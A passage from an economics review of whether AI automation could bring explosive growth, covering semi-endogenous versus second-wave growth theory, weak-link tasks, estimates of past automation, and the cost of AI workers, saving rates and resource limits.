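Economists have tried to decide between the two theories using data on research and productivity from the 1950s onward. Ha and Howitt looked at the growth rate of the research workforce, which fell by more than two thirds between 1953 and the end of the century, both in the United States and in a group of five large economies. American productivity growth did not fall much over that period. In a semi-endogenous model, slower growth in research should eventually slow productivity growth too. Second-wave theory allows productivity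 growth to stay steady as long as a steady share of output goes to research, and the American share stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% from 1957 to 2000.

Ha and Howitt also looked for cointegration, a stable long-run relation between two quantities that each drift over time. Second-wave theory predicts such a relation between research spending and the size of the economy, and they found strong evidence of it. Semi-endogenous theory predicts one between research and the level of productivity, and they found none. When they used each theory to forecast productivity in later years, the semi-endogenous forecasts did much worse because they kept predicting a slowdown that didn't come. In 2008, Jakob Madsen also found support for second-wave theory in data that followed countries over time, but the theory could not explain why productivity grew faster in some countries than in others.

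The missing slowdown is weaker evidence than it seems. Ha and Howitt's own analysis implies that productivity growth responds very slowly to changes in research if β is small, so half a century may be too short to see the effect. Productivity growth has also slowed since then. Kruse-Andersen's *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (2023) used American data from 1953 to 2018 and found evidence against the most widely used kind of fully endogenous model. The results supported several alternatives, including the semi-endogenous model, and the paper forecasts that the slowdown will continue for decades.

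Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 earlier studies. Many supported second-wave theory, but Herzer found at least one serious problem in each of these. Several measured new knowledge by counting patents. America's stock of patents grew by 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2014. If patents were a good measure of knowledge, output per worker would have grown by 4.3% a year, but it grew by only 1.6%. In other studies, the evidence for second-wave theory was that productivity grows faster when a country devotes a larger share of its resources to research. Herzer replies that semi-endogenous theory predicts the same thing for a while after research increases.

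Herzer then ran new tests on data from the United States and 19 other rich countries for 1980 to 2014, using the number of researchers and a broad measure of productivity instead of patents. The results strongly favored semi-endogenous growth. The more recent and more careful tests therefore tend to support that model, but the answer has changed before with the choice of period and measure, and 35 years is a short time for identifying a long-run relation. These tests also don't settle whether research is already close to a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek note that it is hard to tell from the data whether λ and β are both high or both near zero, as they would be at a ceiling.

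### New products that reset the clock

Evidence about individual products seemed to weaken second-wave theory more. In its original form, the theory says that a constant number of researchers working on a product can keep improving it at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues found that in several fields each further improvement takes more research than the last.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept this finding but deny that it applies to the economy as a whole. For example, engineers improved film cameras until there was little left to improve, but digital cameras then gave them sensors, image processing and software to work on. In their model, established firms improve existing products until they run out of ideas, while new firms invent products with fresh room for improvement. Each product becomes harder to improve, but new products keep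 replacing old ones, so overall growth stays constant.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a new product starts at a quality proportional to the current average, so the makers of the first digital cameras benefit from progress made elsewhere. If every new product started at the same fixed quality, the gains from improving old products would be lost when those products disappeared, and the model would become semi-endogenous. The second is that launching a product becomes more expensive as the economy grows more productive. If launch costs rose faster than profits, too few firms would enter, the number of developers per product would rise, and growth would explode.

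Aghion and colleagues cite evidence for both assumptions. Newer groups of American factories have been more productive than older ones, and the number of American firms has grown roughly in line with the population. This evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the exact proportions the model needs, and it all comes from an economy where people did the research.

The difference is large when population growth slows. Aghion and colleagues set the model's parameters so that income per person grows by 2% a year while the population grows by 1%. If population growth stops, growth in income per person falls only to 1.78%. In a semi-endogenous model, it would eventually fall to zero. In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth can continue without more researchers, but a larger workforce can't keep accelerating it. The number of products grows with the population, as in earlier second-wave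 models, so if AI workers count as part of the population, a growing AI workforce would also be spread over more products.

Long-run growth in the model also depends heavily on where extra research goes. A 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises growth by almost half a percentage point, but the same subsidy for inventing new ones lowers it by 0.43 points because the additional competitors reduce the profits that pay for improvements. If AI made it much easier to launch new products but not to improve them, the same effect could slow growth. Aghion and colleagues warn that these figures are only illustrative and that the model leaves out benefits that one firm's inventions might have for others.

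### Too many products

Trammell has found a problem that affects nearly all second-wave models. If growth is slow because researchers are spread over too many products, an economy could grow faster by having fewer products.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 researchers working on 100 products, and each product improves by 2% a year. The economy then stops making half of the products and moves their researchers to the others, which now have 20 researchers each. If λ is 1, the remaining products improve by 4% a year. People lose some choice, and with the degree of substitution between products that Aghion and colleagues use, this is equivalent to an immediate fall in consumption of about 21%. The economy catches up with its old path in about 12 years and then pulls further ahead every year.

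It could then repeat the process. Trammell shows that in almost all of these models, an economy that reduced its range of products quickly enough could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Infinite output requires a range of products that can shrink toward zero and researchers who can change fields instantly, but having fewer products would bring enormous gains even under more realistic limits. In a later version of the argument, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), permanently reducing variety to early modern levels benefits people as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of consumption.

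Any country could have tried this, and a large company or foundation could have tried it on a smaller scale. It seems unlikely that everyone overlooked such an easy way to become rich, so Trammell concludes that the spread of research over more products is probably not the main reason growth failed to accelerate. Trammell considers it possible but much less plausible that economies have been extraordinarily wasteful, with firms spending generations reinventing slightly different versions of the same things because each wanted its own patent. In that case, AI researchers could bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating well enough to concentrate on a few products, even if they couldn't build anything and didn't outnumber the human researchers of the past.

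Young's model avoids infinite output because a larger team improves a single product only slightly more than a smaller team does. In the earlier example, doubling the team raised the improvement in the next version only from 20% to 25%, and each further doubling would raise it by a smaller proportion. Young found that an ideal planner would choose fewer products and faster improvement than the market does, but the gain would be finite.

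Accepting this solution weakens the original theory. If thousands of extra researchers can hardly speed up work on a product, a growing research workforce would not have accelerated growth much even with a fixed number of products. The ceiling would then explain the steady growth of the twentieth century almost by itself, leaving little role for the spread of research over more products. The 2026 paper also calls the assumption of such steeply diminishing returns "empirically questionable".

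Aghion and colleagues responded to Trammell's point by adding a ceiling to their model, set high enough that firms never reach it under present conditions. This avoids the absurd result, but it also means that research in the model can speed up by an unknown amount before reaching the ceiling. Pietro Peretto's 2018 model removes a different weakness of second-wave theory, its reliance on a β of exactly zero, but according to Trammell, doing so makes the problem of excess variety worse.

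### Whether AI research could raise the ceiling

If human research has a ceiling, it may not apply to AI. Expanding human research requires adding people, whose separate brains communicate slowly. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI developers could instead build larger systems whose parts work closely together, so returns to extra computing power would diminish more slowly. Some progress comes from combining existing ideas, and a large system might consider combinations that no person could keep in mind at once. Better hardware could weaken the limit further by letting more work happen in parallel, though it would help less when researchers have to wait for something in the outside world, such as a crop to grow.

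If so, the ceiling would rise as technology improved:

growth rate of A = h(A) × f(R)

Here f(R) levels off as research input R grows, and h(A) describes how the ceiling depends on the level of technology A. If h eventually stops rising, technology ends up growing at a faster but constant rate. If h keeps rising in proportion to some power of A, however small, growth is hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek say that people can only speculate today about the shape of h.

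The full-automation example shows how little the distinction can matter within a century. Suppose again that research is at its ceiling and that technology initially grows by 2% a year and output by 10%. If the ceiling rises by 10% each time technology doubles, output growth reaches 30% after about 51 years instead of 55, even though growth is now hyperbolic. If the ceiling doubles each time technology doubles, it takes about 33 years, only about five years longer than in the semi-endogenous model.

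## The case that unautomated tasks matter more than the growth theory

In the comparisons so far, AI does all the work, at least in production. If people still have to do even a few essential tasks, growth may speed up only slowly, whichever theory of technology is right. Economists call such tasks weak links, because they limit output as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. One well-known version of the idea is named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

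Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it quite possible that AI will speed up growth, but expects most of the gain to come only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold production back. The dangers might come sooner, since damage to just one part of the economy, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

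### Why unlimited output in most tasks is not enough

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat production as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. People do each task until someone automates it, and from then on machines do it. Total output is a kind of average of what the economy produces in each task, and σ, which they take to be below 1, determines which kind. If σ is 0.5 and the tasks are equally important, the formula is

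Y = A ÷ (average of 1/y)

where y is the output of a single task. The same kind of average gives the speed of a journey. A driver who covered nine tenths of a route instantly would still need a tenth of the original time for the rest, so the average speed could rise at most tenfold.

Suppose there are ten tasks, each with an output of 1, and A is 1, so total output is also 1. If AI makes output unlimited in nine of them, 1/y falls to zero for those nine, the average across all ten falls to 0.1, and total output rises to 10. If AI did the same for 99 tasks out of 100, total output would rise to 100. In either case, better machines can then add nothing more, so it doesn't matter whether exponential or hyperbolic growth produced them.

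The tenfold limit assumes that the output of the last task stays the same, but the people who used to do the other nine could move to it. If people originally did all ten tasks and are equally good at each, moving everyone to the last task gives it ten times as many workers, and total output can rise 100-fold. In general, if people still do a share u of the tasks, unlimited output in the others multiplies total output by (1/u)^(σ/(1−σ)) when nobody moves and by (1/u)^(1/(1−σ)) when everybody does.

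| σ | 90% of tasks, nobody moves | 90% of tasks, everybody moves | 99% of tasks, nobody moves | 99% of tasks, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8× | 18× | 3.2× | 320× |
| 0.3 | 2.7× | 27× | 7.2× | 720× |
| 0.5 | 10× | 100× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 0.75 | 1,000× | 10,000× | 1 million× | 100 million× |

Economists usually estimate small GDP gains from automating cognitive work in the present economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that such work, which a person could do remotely on a computer, earns about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, unlimited output of all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Jones's essay later appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and the journal's managing editor summarizes it in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In that summary, cognitive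 labor makes up half of all inputs, and replacing it raises GDP by 19%, which matches the formula's result with σ at 0.2.

These figures also assume that displaced workers don't move to the remaining human tasks, which makes them a better guide to AI's immediate effect than to its eventual one. If those workers doubled the workforce in these tasks and did them equally well, Jones and Tonetti's production function would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. If investment then made machines abundant in the tasks they already do, output would reach about three times its old level.

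An economy can also keep growing by automating more tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output can grow at a steady exponential rate. In their example, people still earn about two thirds of all income in the long run, even though their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. The reason, which William Baumol described in 1967, is that when one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its goods become cheap and buyers spend a smaller share of their income on them. If output in one of the ten tasks above rose 100-fold, total output would rise by 11%, and that task's share of spending would fall from 10% to about 0.1%. Farming's share of spending has fallen in a similar way as farms have become more productive. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

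Growth theory still matters, because A multiplies the output of every task, including those that people do. If AI research made A rise fast enough, output could take off despite the weak links. But research also consists of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the task model to AI research and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks. Greater efficiency is like having more researchers of the same ability. A model that ignores this difference implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

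### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks for each of several industries and for private business as a whole. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something people could do in principle. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

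Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines took over used, on average, at least as much labor as the ones people kept. To support this, they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex calculation, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are not. People need a lot of time for work they find hard, so firms have the most to gain from automating it.

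The assumption matters because when machines take over a task, its workers can concentrate on the tasks that remain, which raises the measured productivity of labor even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3, losing 1.7% of human tasks a year adds 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points, to the annual growth of that measure. It grew by only 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023, which leaves no room for people getting better at their tasks, apart from the gains from schooling, which the official data already subtract. Machines must then account for almost all the growth in productivity, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

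If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving as fast as they did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Better machines would have made a fixed set of tasks ever cheaper, until those tasks earned almost no income and further improvements hardly raised productivity.

In this account, automating a task contributes nothing by itself. A firm replaces a worker when the machine costs the same, so it saves no money at first. The gain comes over the following years, as the machine keeps improving in a way the worker would not have.

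The 87% depends heavily on its inputs. With σ at 0.1, it falls to 57%. If firms automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little evidence that machines improved faster. In a January 2026 version, which put the lost growth at essentially 100%, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The exercise also assumes that inventors would have worked just as hard on machines even if there had been nothing new to automate, which Jones and Tonetti concede need not be true.

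### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti combine this account with a semi-endogenous model to make their forecasts. In this model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, the returns to research are one third, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending.

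In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. They try three assumptions about the last human tasks: machines eventually take over all of them, never take over the final 3%, or keep reducing the human share without ever reaching zero. Growth becomes explosive under the first assumption. Under the second, it falls toward 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. But the three paths would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

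In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This economy starts out growing twice as fast as the real one, so the lengths of time are more informative than the dates. Even at the computer industry's pace, weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years. Jones gives somewhat higher figures in slides for a May 2026 talk, with growth of 13% instead of 10% by 2040.

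Jones and Tonetti also derive a condition for hyperbolic growth that does the same job as λ/β + α > 1. In the case where the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero, growth is hyperbolic if Φ is above 1, where

Φ ≈ (growth in people's own productivity + x/(1−σ)) ÷ growth in output

and x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For private business this is (0.5% + 2.4%) ÷ 3%, or just under 1. For computers it is about 2. The returns to research don't appear in the approximation because Jones and Tonetti infer from past growth how much research has achieved. The value of σ does appear, and it makes a large difference. If everything else in the approximation stays the same, a σ of 0.5 raises the figure for private business to 1.3, while a σ of 0.1 lowers it to 0.8.

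A more exact calculation gives 0.95 for private business, so growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. In the January version the same quantity was above 1, so growth was hyperbolic even in the business-as-usual economy. Yet income in 2060 was only 19% above its old trend in that version, compared with 13% in the March version. Switching from explosive to exponential growth in the long run barely changed the forecast for the next few decades, which is good evidence for the weak-links view, at least if automation keeps to its historical pace.

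### How fast automation would have to advance

The same model shows how much faster automation would have to be. Once machines are abundant and their share of income is steady, output per worker grows at the rate

growth in people's own productivity + x/(1−σ)

If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over 21% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate the list of human tasks would halve about every three and a half years, whereas since 1950 it has halved about every 40 years. If σ is 0.5, machines would have to take over 15% a year, halving the list roughly every five years. These rates would only hold growth at 30%, and for growth to keep accelerating, each halving would have to come sooner than the last.

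Growth could be explosive for a while even if some weak links are permanent. If machines already do 81% of tasks, as ChatGPT estimated, automating all but the last 3% would raise the limit on output about 14-fold at a σ of 0.3. An economy growing by 30% a year, which is explosive by Davidson's definition, would take ten years to expand that much before slowing down again. Forecasts of this century therefore depend more on how quickly machines take over most of the remaining fifth of tasks than on whether they ever take over the last few.

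### When automation outpaces investment

Jones and Tonetti's slow forecasts come from slow automation and a low σ. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a very similar production function, again with σ below 1, but allows much faster automation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the difficulty of the hardest task AI can do grows exponentially over time.

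Whether AI eventually automates every human task depends on how difficult the hardest ones are. Because the human brain has a finite capacity for computation, there may be a most difficult task, which AI will eventually be able to do. Alternatively, there may be a long tail of ever harder tasks, in which case people will always have some work left. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats this as the main difference among the scenarios it summarizes.

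Their most surprising result is that weak links can stop mattering well before machines can do everything. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 machines, and a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. If 60% of tasks need people, there are too few workers to keep up with the machines, so those tasks are the weak link. If only 40% of tasks need people, 80 workers can keep those tasks level with the rest, and the other 20 can work alongside the machines. An extra machine then frees some of those 20 workers' time for the tasks that need people, so it adds as much to output as an extra worker would. The economy behaves like the AK model, although 40% of tasks still need people.

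This lasts until the economy has 150 machines. At that point the human tasks need all 100 workers, and another machine adds less unless AI has taken over more tasks. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. While automation is ahead, labor is plentiful and wages fall to what a machine earns, but they recover when capital catches up and labor becomes scarce.

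They simulate four cases. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth and wages continue much as they have for the past century. If AI can do everything within 20 years, or within five, growth is around ten times faster, especially in the five-year case, and wages collapse. In the last case, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, such as cognitive jobs, but leaves a long tail of harder ones, so wages collapse and later rise again. The five- and 20-year periods come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The simulations therefore don't show that fast automation is likely, but they show that if it happens, very fast growth is possible even with a σ below 1.

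### The dispute over the pace

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but rejects the numbers. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks the model's equations would give about that result with a faster rate of automation. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when single-task systems began to give way to systems that carry what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which is too early to show much of the effect.

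Much of the disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because robots now mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering.

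History offers some support for Jones's caution. Of the industries that Jones and Tonetti measured, the computer industry automated fastest, at 4.2% of its remaining human tasks a year. Explosive growth would require about five times that rate across the whole economy. In the May slides, Jones recalls Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones also gives self-driving cars as an example of slow change, since the American defense research agency DARPA held a contest for them in 2005, more than 20 years ago. But these were attempts to automate one job at a time. Developers of a system that could learn most jobs would not have to repeat the whole effort for each one, so the old rates may be a poor guide to how quickly it would automate work.

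*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also objects to the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In practice, companies would direct research at whatever was holding production back. This seems to be Coey's most serious point. In the task model, the last human tasks can still account for most of the economy's income, so whoever automated them would collect an enormous reward. The model leaves out this incentive, though it might not be enough if the tasks are truly hard to automate.

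Coey also proposes adding a stock of digital workers that investment can expand. This would change less than it appears to, because the machines in Jones and Tonetti's model already replace people perfectly in any task they can do, and investment already adds more of them. More digital workers would still not help with a task that none of them could do. Coey's remaining suggestions are that AI might improve itself faster than it improves other technology, that it might make research more productive, and that better machines might help people with the tasks they keep. The last of these would directly loosen the limit on output. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

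### Which value of σ applies when AI can do everything

Jones and Tonetti take their σ of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. A review by Gechert and colleagues puts the average estimate at 0.3, while other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates also reflect firms automating new tasks when machines become cheaper, so Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between the tasks themselves must be harder still. They also point to computers, whose share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power multiplied. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen.

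All this evidence comes from an economy in which machines could not do most of the work that people kept. It is relevant as long as that remains true, so a study that found a very low σ in past data would be a good reason to expect slow growth even if people keep only 5% of tasks. But if AI can do all ten tasks in the earlier example, doubling the number of machines doubles the output of every task, and total output doubles whether σ is 0.1 or 0.9. Bayesian Investor is right that the elasticity then stops mattering as far as human labor is concerned, and the study would no longer be a reason to expect slow growth.

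Some other scarce input could still limit growth. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of something like minerals can end growth and make wages fall further. People may also insist on human priests or judges, however capable the machines are, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages rising. How much either would slow growth depends on how easily an economy can use less of a scarce material, or how readily people would accept a machine in place of a priest. Estimates of how firms have replaced workers with machines don't measure either.

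## How cheaply and quickly AI workers can be built

The initial growth rate of an economy with AI labor depends on how much each AI worker costs, which growth theory does not determine. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how low that cost must be for output to grow by 30% a year even if technology never improves.

### The threshold

Their production function is

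Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L counts workers, human or AI, and K is all other capital. The economy saves a share s of its output and puts a fraction f of those savings into AI workers, at c dollars each. Before anything wears out, it gains

AI workers per year = s × f × Y ÷ c

other capital per year = s × (1 − f) × Y

Growth is fastest when f is 0.7, the same as labor's exponent. Output then grows in the long run at a rate of

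1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

minus the rate at which AI workers and capital wear out. The number 1,262 comes from the American economy of 2019, which produced about $20 trillion with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Halving the cost of an AI worker raises the first term by 62% rather than 100%, because each AI worker also needs other capital, which has not become cheaper.

If nothing wears out, growth reaches 30% when

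c = $150,000 × s^(10/7)

An economy that saves 20% of its output therefore needs AI workers that cost $15,000 or less.

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. They took Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and assumed that AI software could match the brain's efficiency. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, cost about $30,000. They assumed that its owner would use 40% of its capacity for three years and spend another $30,000 on electricity. At $15,000 per worker, the minimum saving rate is 20%, which is normal for Western countries.

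This figure spreads the price of a chip over three years of use, which gives the cost of running an AI worker for a year, but the equation needs the cost of building one. On the same assumptions, the chips for one AI worker cost about $19,000 before electricity, which raises the minimum saving rate to 23%. Wear matters more, because a chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if everything wore out at 30% a year, the minimum saving rate for a $15,000 AI worker would double to 40%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much.

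### The cost in 2026

Those prices are now three years old. No company yet sells an AI system that can replace a worker at every task, so a current estimate has to start from the cost of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which works out to $50,000 per H100, including the building and its equipment. If an AI worker needs as much of a chip as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, it would cost about $31,000 to build. Spreading that over three years and adding electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour gives a total of about $11,000 a year.

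*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI development and the economy affect each other, supplies the other numbers. The world saves about 27% of its output. Computing hardware loses 30% of its value a year, and other capital loses 6.5%. Putting these into Erdil and Besiroglu's equations gives the following results.

| Cost of building one AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth if nothing wears out | Saving rate needed with wear | Growth at 27% saving, with wear |
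|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 12% | 20% | 47% |
| $15,000 | 20% | 34% | 19% |
| $31,000 | 33% | 57% | 4.5% |
| $150,000 | 100% | impossible | none |

At the 2026 price of $31,000, accumulating AI workers would give growth of 4.5% a year, which is fast but far from explosive. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the price is for an AI worker that runs day and night, but only one person's output is counted. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the AI worker were equally productive for all 8,760, the cost of one person's work would fall to about $7,000 and growth would be 47% a year.

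The estimate of the brain's computation is even less certain. At the upper end of Carlsmith's range, 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker would have cost $150,000 at 2023 prices, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth then looks unlikely without cheaper computing. They expected hardware costs to halve about every two and a half years. Software may matter more, since Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A tenfold fall would cut the cost of the $31,000 worker to about $3,000. But these price falls are for tasks AI could already do, and a system that first matches people at every task might need far more computing power than a brain does.

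Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation also leaves out the effect of demand on chip prices. If AI workers became profitable everywhere at once, buyers would bid up those prices until chip factories could expand.

### Delays and the cost of hurrying

New factories take time to build, which slows growth. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this loss as minor, but in an example in their appendix, growth falls to about 60% of what it would otherwise be. This effect is small compared with the uncertainty about the cost of an AI worker, but it can still determine whether growth is explosive. An economy that would grow by 30% a year with no delay grows by 21% if the average delay is two years, and by 19% if it is three. With a three-year delay, AI workers would have to cost 40% as much for the economy to grow by 30%.

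Two or three years is a realistic time for adding chip production capacity. *GATE* cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Its model also makes capital more expensive when it is built quickly. If an economy spends as much on ordinary capital in one year as its existing stock is worth, the stock grows by only 73% before wear, and the other 27% of the spending is lost. (A table in the paper puts this loss at 70%, which doesn't fit the paper's equation.) At 30% growth, each unit of new capital costs about 18% more than it would without this effect. GATE assumes that the extra cost rises more steeply for computing hardware.

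China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, which suggests how fast an economy can expand in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu think that doubling the best rate is not far-fetched when AI can help with the construction. But China was copying factories that already existed elsewhere and could import the machines to fill them, which the world as a whole can't do.

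### Whether people would keep saving

Cheap AI workers would not bring fast growth if people stopped investing. Trammell and Korinek base their view that saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration on the standard economic account of how people choose between spending now and later:

growth of consumption = (return on investment − impatience) ÷ reluctance

GATE assumes that people discount the future at 5% a year, and it sets their reluctance to consume far less in one year than in another at 1.45. If investments return 40% a year, they save enough for their consumption to grow by 24% a year. If better technology raises the return to 80%, their consumption grows by 52% a year. Consumption can't outgrow output forever, so output has to accelerate too.

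Under the formula, when AI labor can be accumulated and returns are very high, people end up saving a share of output close to 1 divided by their reluctance. That share is 69% at GATE's default reluctance and falls to a low of 17% at a reluctance of 6, the highest value the model allows.

This argument bears more on whether growth accelerates than on when. At a reluctance of 6, investments would have to return 185% a year before consumption grew by 30%. Who owns the capital could also matter. Automation moves income from wages to capital, which would raise saving because people who live mainly on capital currently save more than wage earners. But if retired people own most of the capital, they may prefer to spend it.

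### What the best investment plan looks like

GATE calculates how a planner maximizing people's long-run consumption would divide output among consumption, computing hardware, AI research and other capital, rather than fixing the saving rate in advance. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or nearly a quarter of world output. People earn about $50 trillion a year for work that AI might take over, so even a huge investment pays for itself if it brings full automation sooner.

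Actual investment was far below this. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest, is a $500 billion commitment. Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research and that investors doubt whether full automation is possible. The planner still invested about 15% of world output. They suggest other explanations, including fear of regulation and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but can't identify the main one. They conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something that the model omits.

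One such omission could be how hard it is to expand chip production. At $50,000 per H100, $25 trillion would buy the computing power of 500 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of a little over 15 million H100s. Even if half the money went to research, the planner would order many times the existing stock in a single year.

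In GATE's default run, the world economy also grew by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. When they added both frictions above and assumed that workers who lose their jobs to AI never find new ones, growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. The model holds technology outside AI constant, which makes its forecasts too low, but it also leaves out robots and the time businesses take to adopt AI. Its results are better evidence that investment could be very profitable than that it could happen so quickly.

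### Land and other fixed resources

Investment can't produce more land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, with no clear upward trend. Suppose the share is exactly 5%, AI can do all work, and technology improves by 1% a year for reasons outside the model. Everything except land can then be accumulated, so α is 0.95.

Long-run growth in the exogenous model equals technology's growth rate divided by 1 − α, so here it settles at 1% ÷ 0.05, or 20% a year. That is about ten times faster than growth in rich countries today. The land constraint keeps growth from rising further, so it never becomes explosive unless AI workers are so cheap that it starts out above 20%.

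If technology responds to research, land has a much smaller effect. With λ/β at 0.32, λ/β + α is 1.27, and growth is still hyperbolic because the sum is above 1. Each tenfold rise in output raises the growth rate by 63%, compared with about 75% if land didn't matter. Land's share of income would have to rise from 5% to 32% before growth stopped accelerating. The choice of growth model therefore matters here, because the same 5% share permanently limits growth in the exogenous model but only slightly slows it in the semi-endogenous one.

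The difference could take a very long time to appear, though. In the exogenous model, if a tenth of capital wears out each year, growth that starts at 5% reaches only 10% after 50 years and 14% after a century. Over a few decades, the price of AI workers would again matter more than the eventual limit.

Both calculations assume that land's share of income stays constant as everything else grows. If machines can't easily replace a resource, its share rises and it eventually limits output. Growth then depends on finding ways to use less of it. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier over longer periods. They expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period before any such limit takes effect. But with λ/β below 1, growth would eventually slow even if AI did all production and research.

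The economy could expand a great deal before running out of land. About 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are urban or built-up. If built-up land had to grow in step with output, the economy could grow by 30% a year for about 16 years before covering the rest. Heat is a more distant limit. GATE assumes that computers can use at most 1% of the energy that reaches the earth from the sun. At the efficiency of the New Carlisle data center, that much energy would power roughly 450 AI workers for every human worker.

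Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the risk from bottlenecks nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since agriculture began, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped responding to output. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower the estimate to between 10% and 33%, because the known resources leave so much room for growth. Both estimates rely on a single past bottleneck, which is very little evidence for any such number.

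### Chips and electricity

The AI workforce would start small. On Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, 15 million H100s could run about 24 million AI workers, compared with 3.6 billion human workers worldwide. At $31,000 per AI worker, matching the human workforce in number would cost about $112 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

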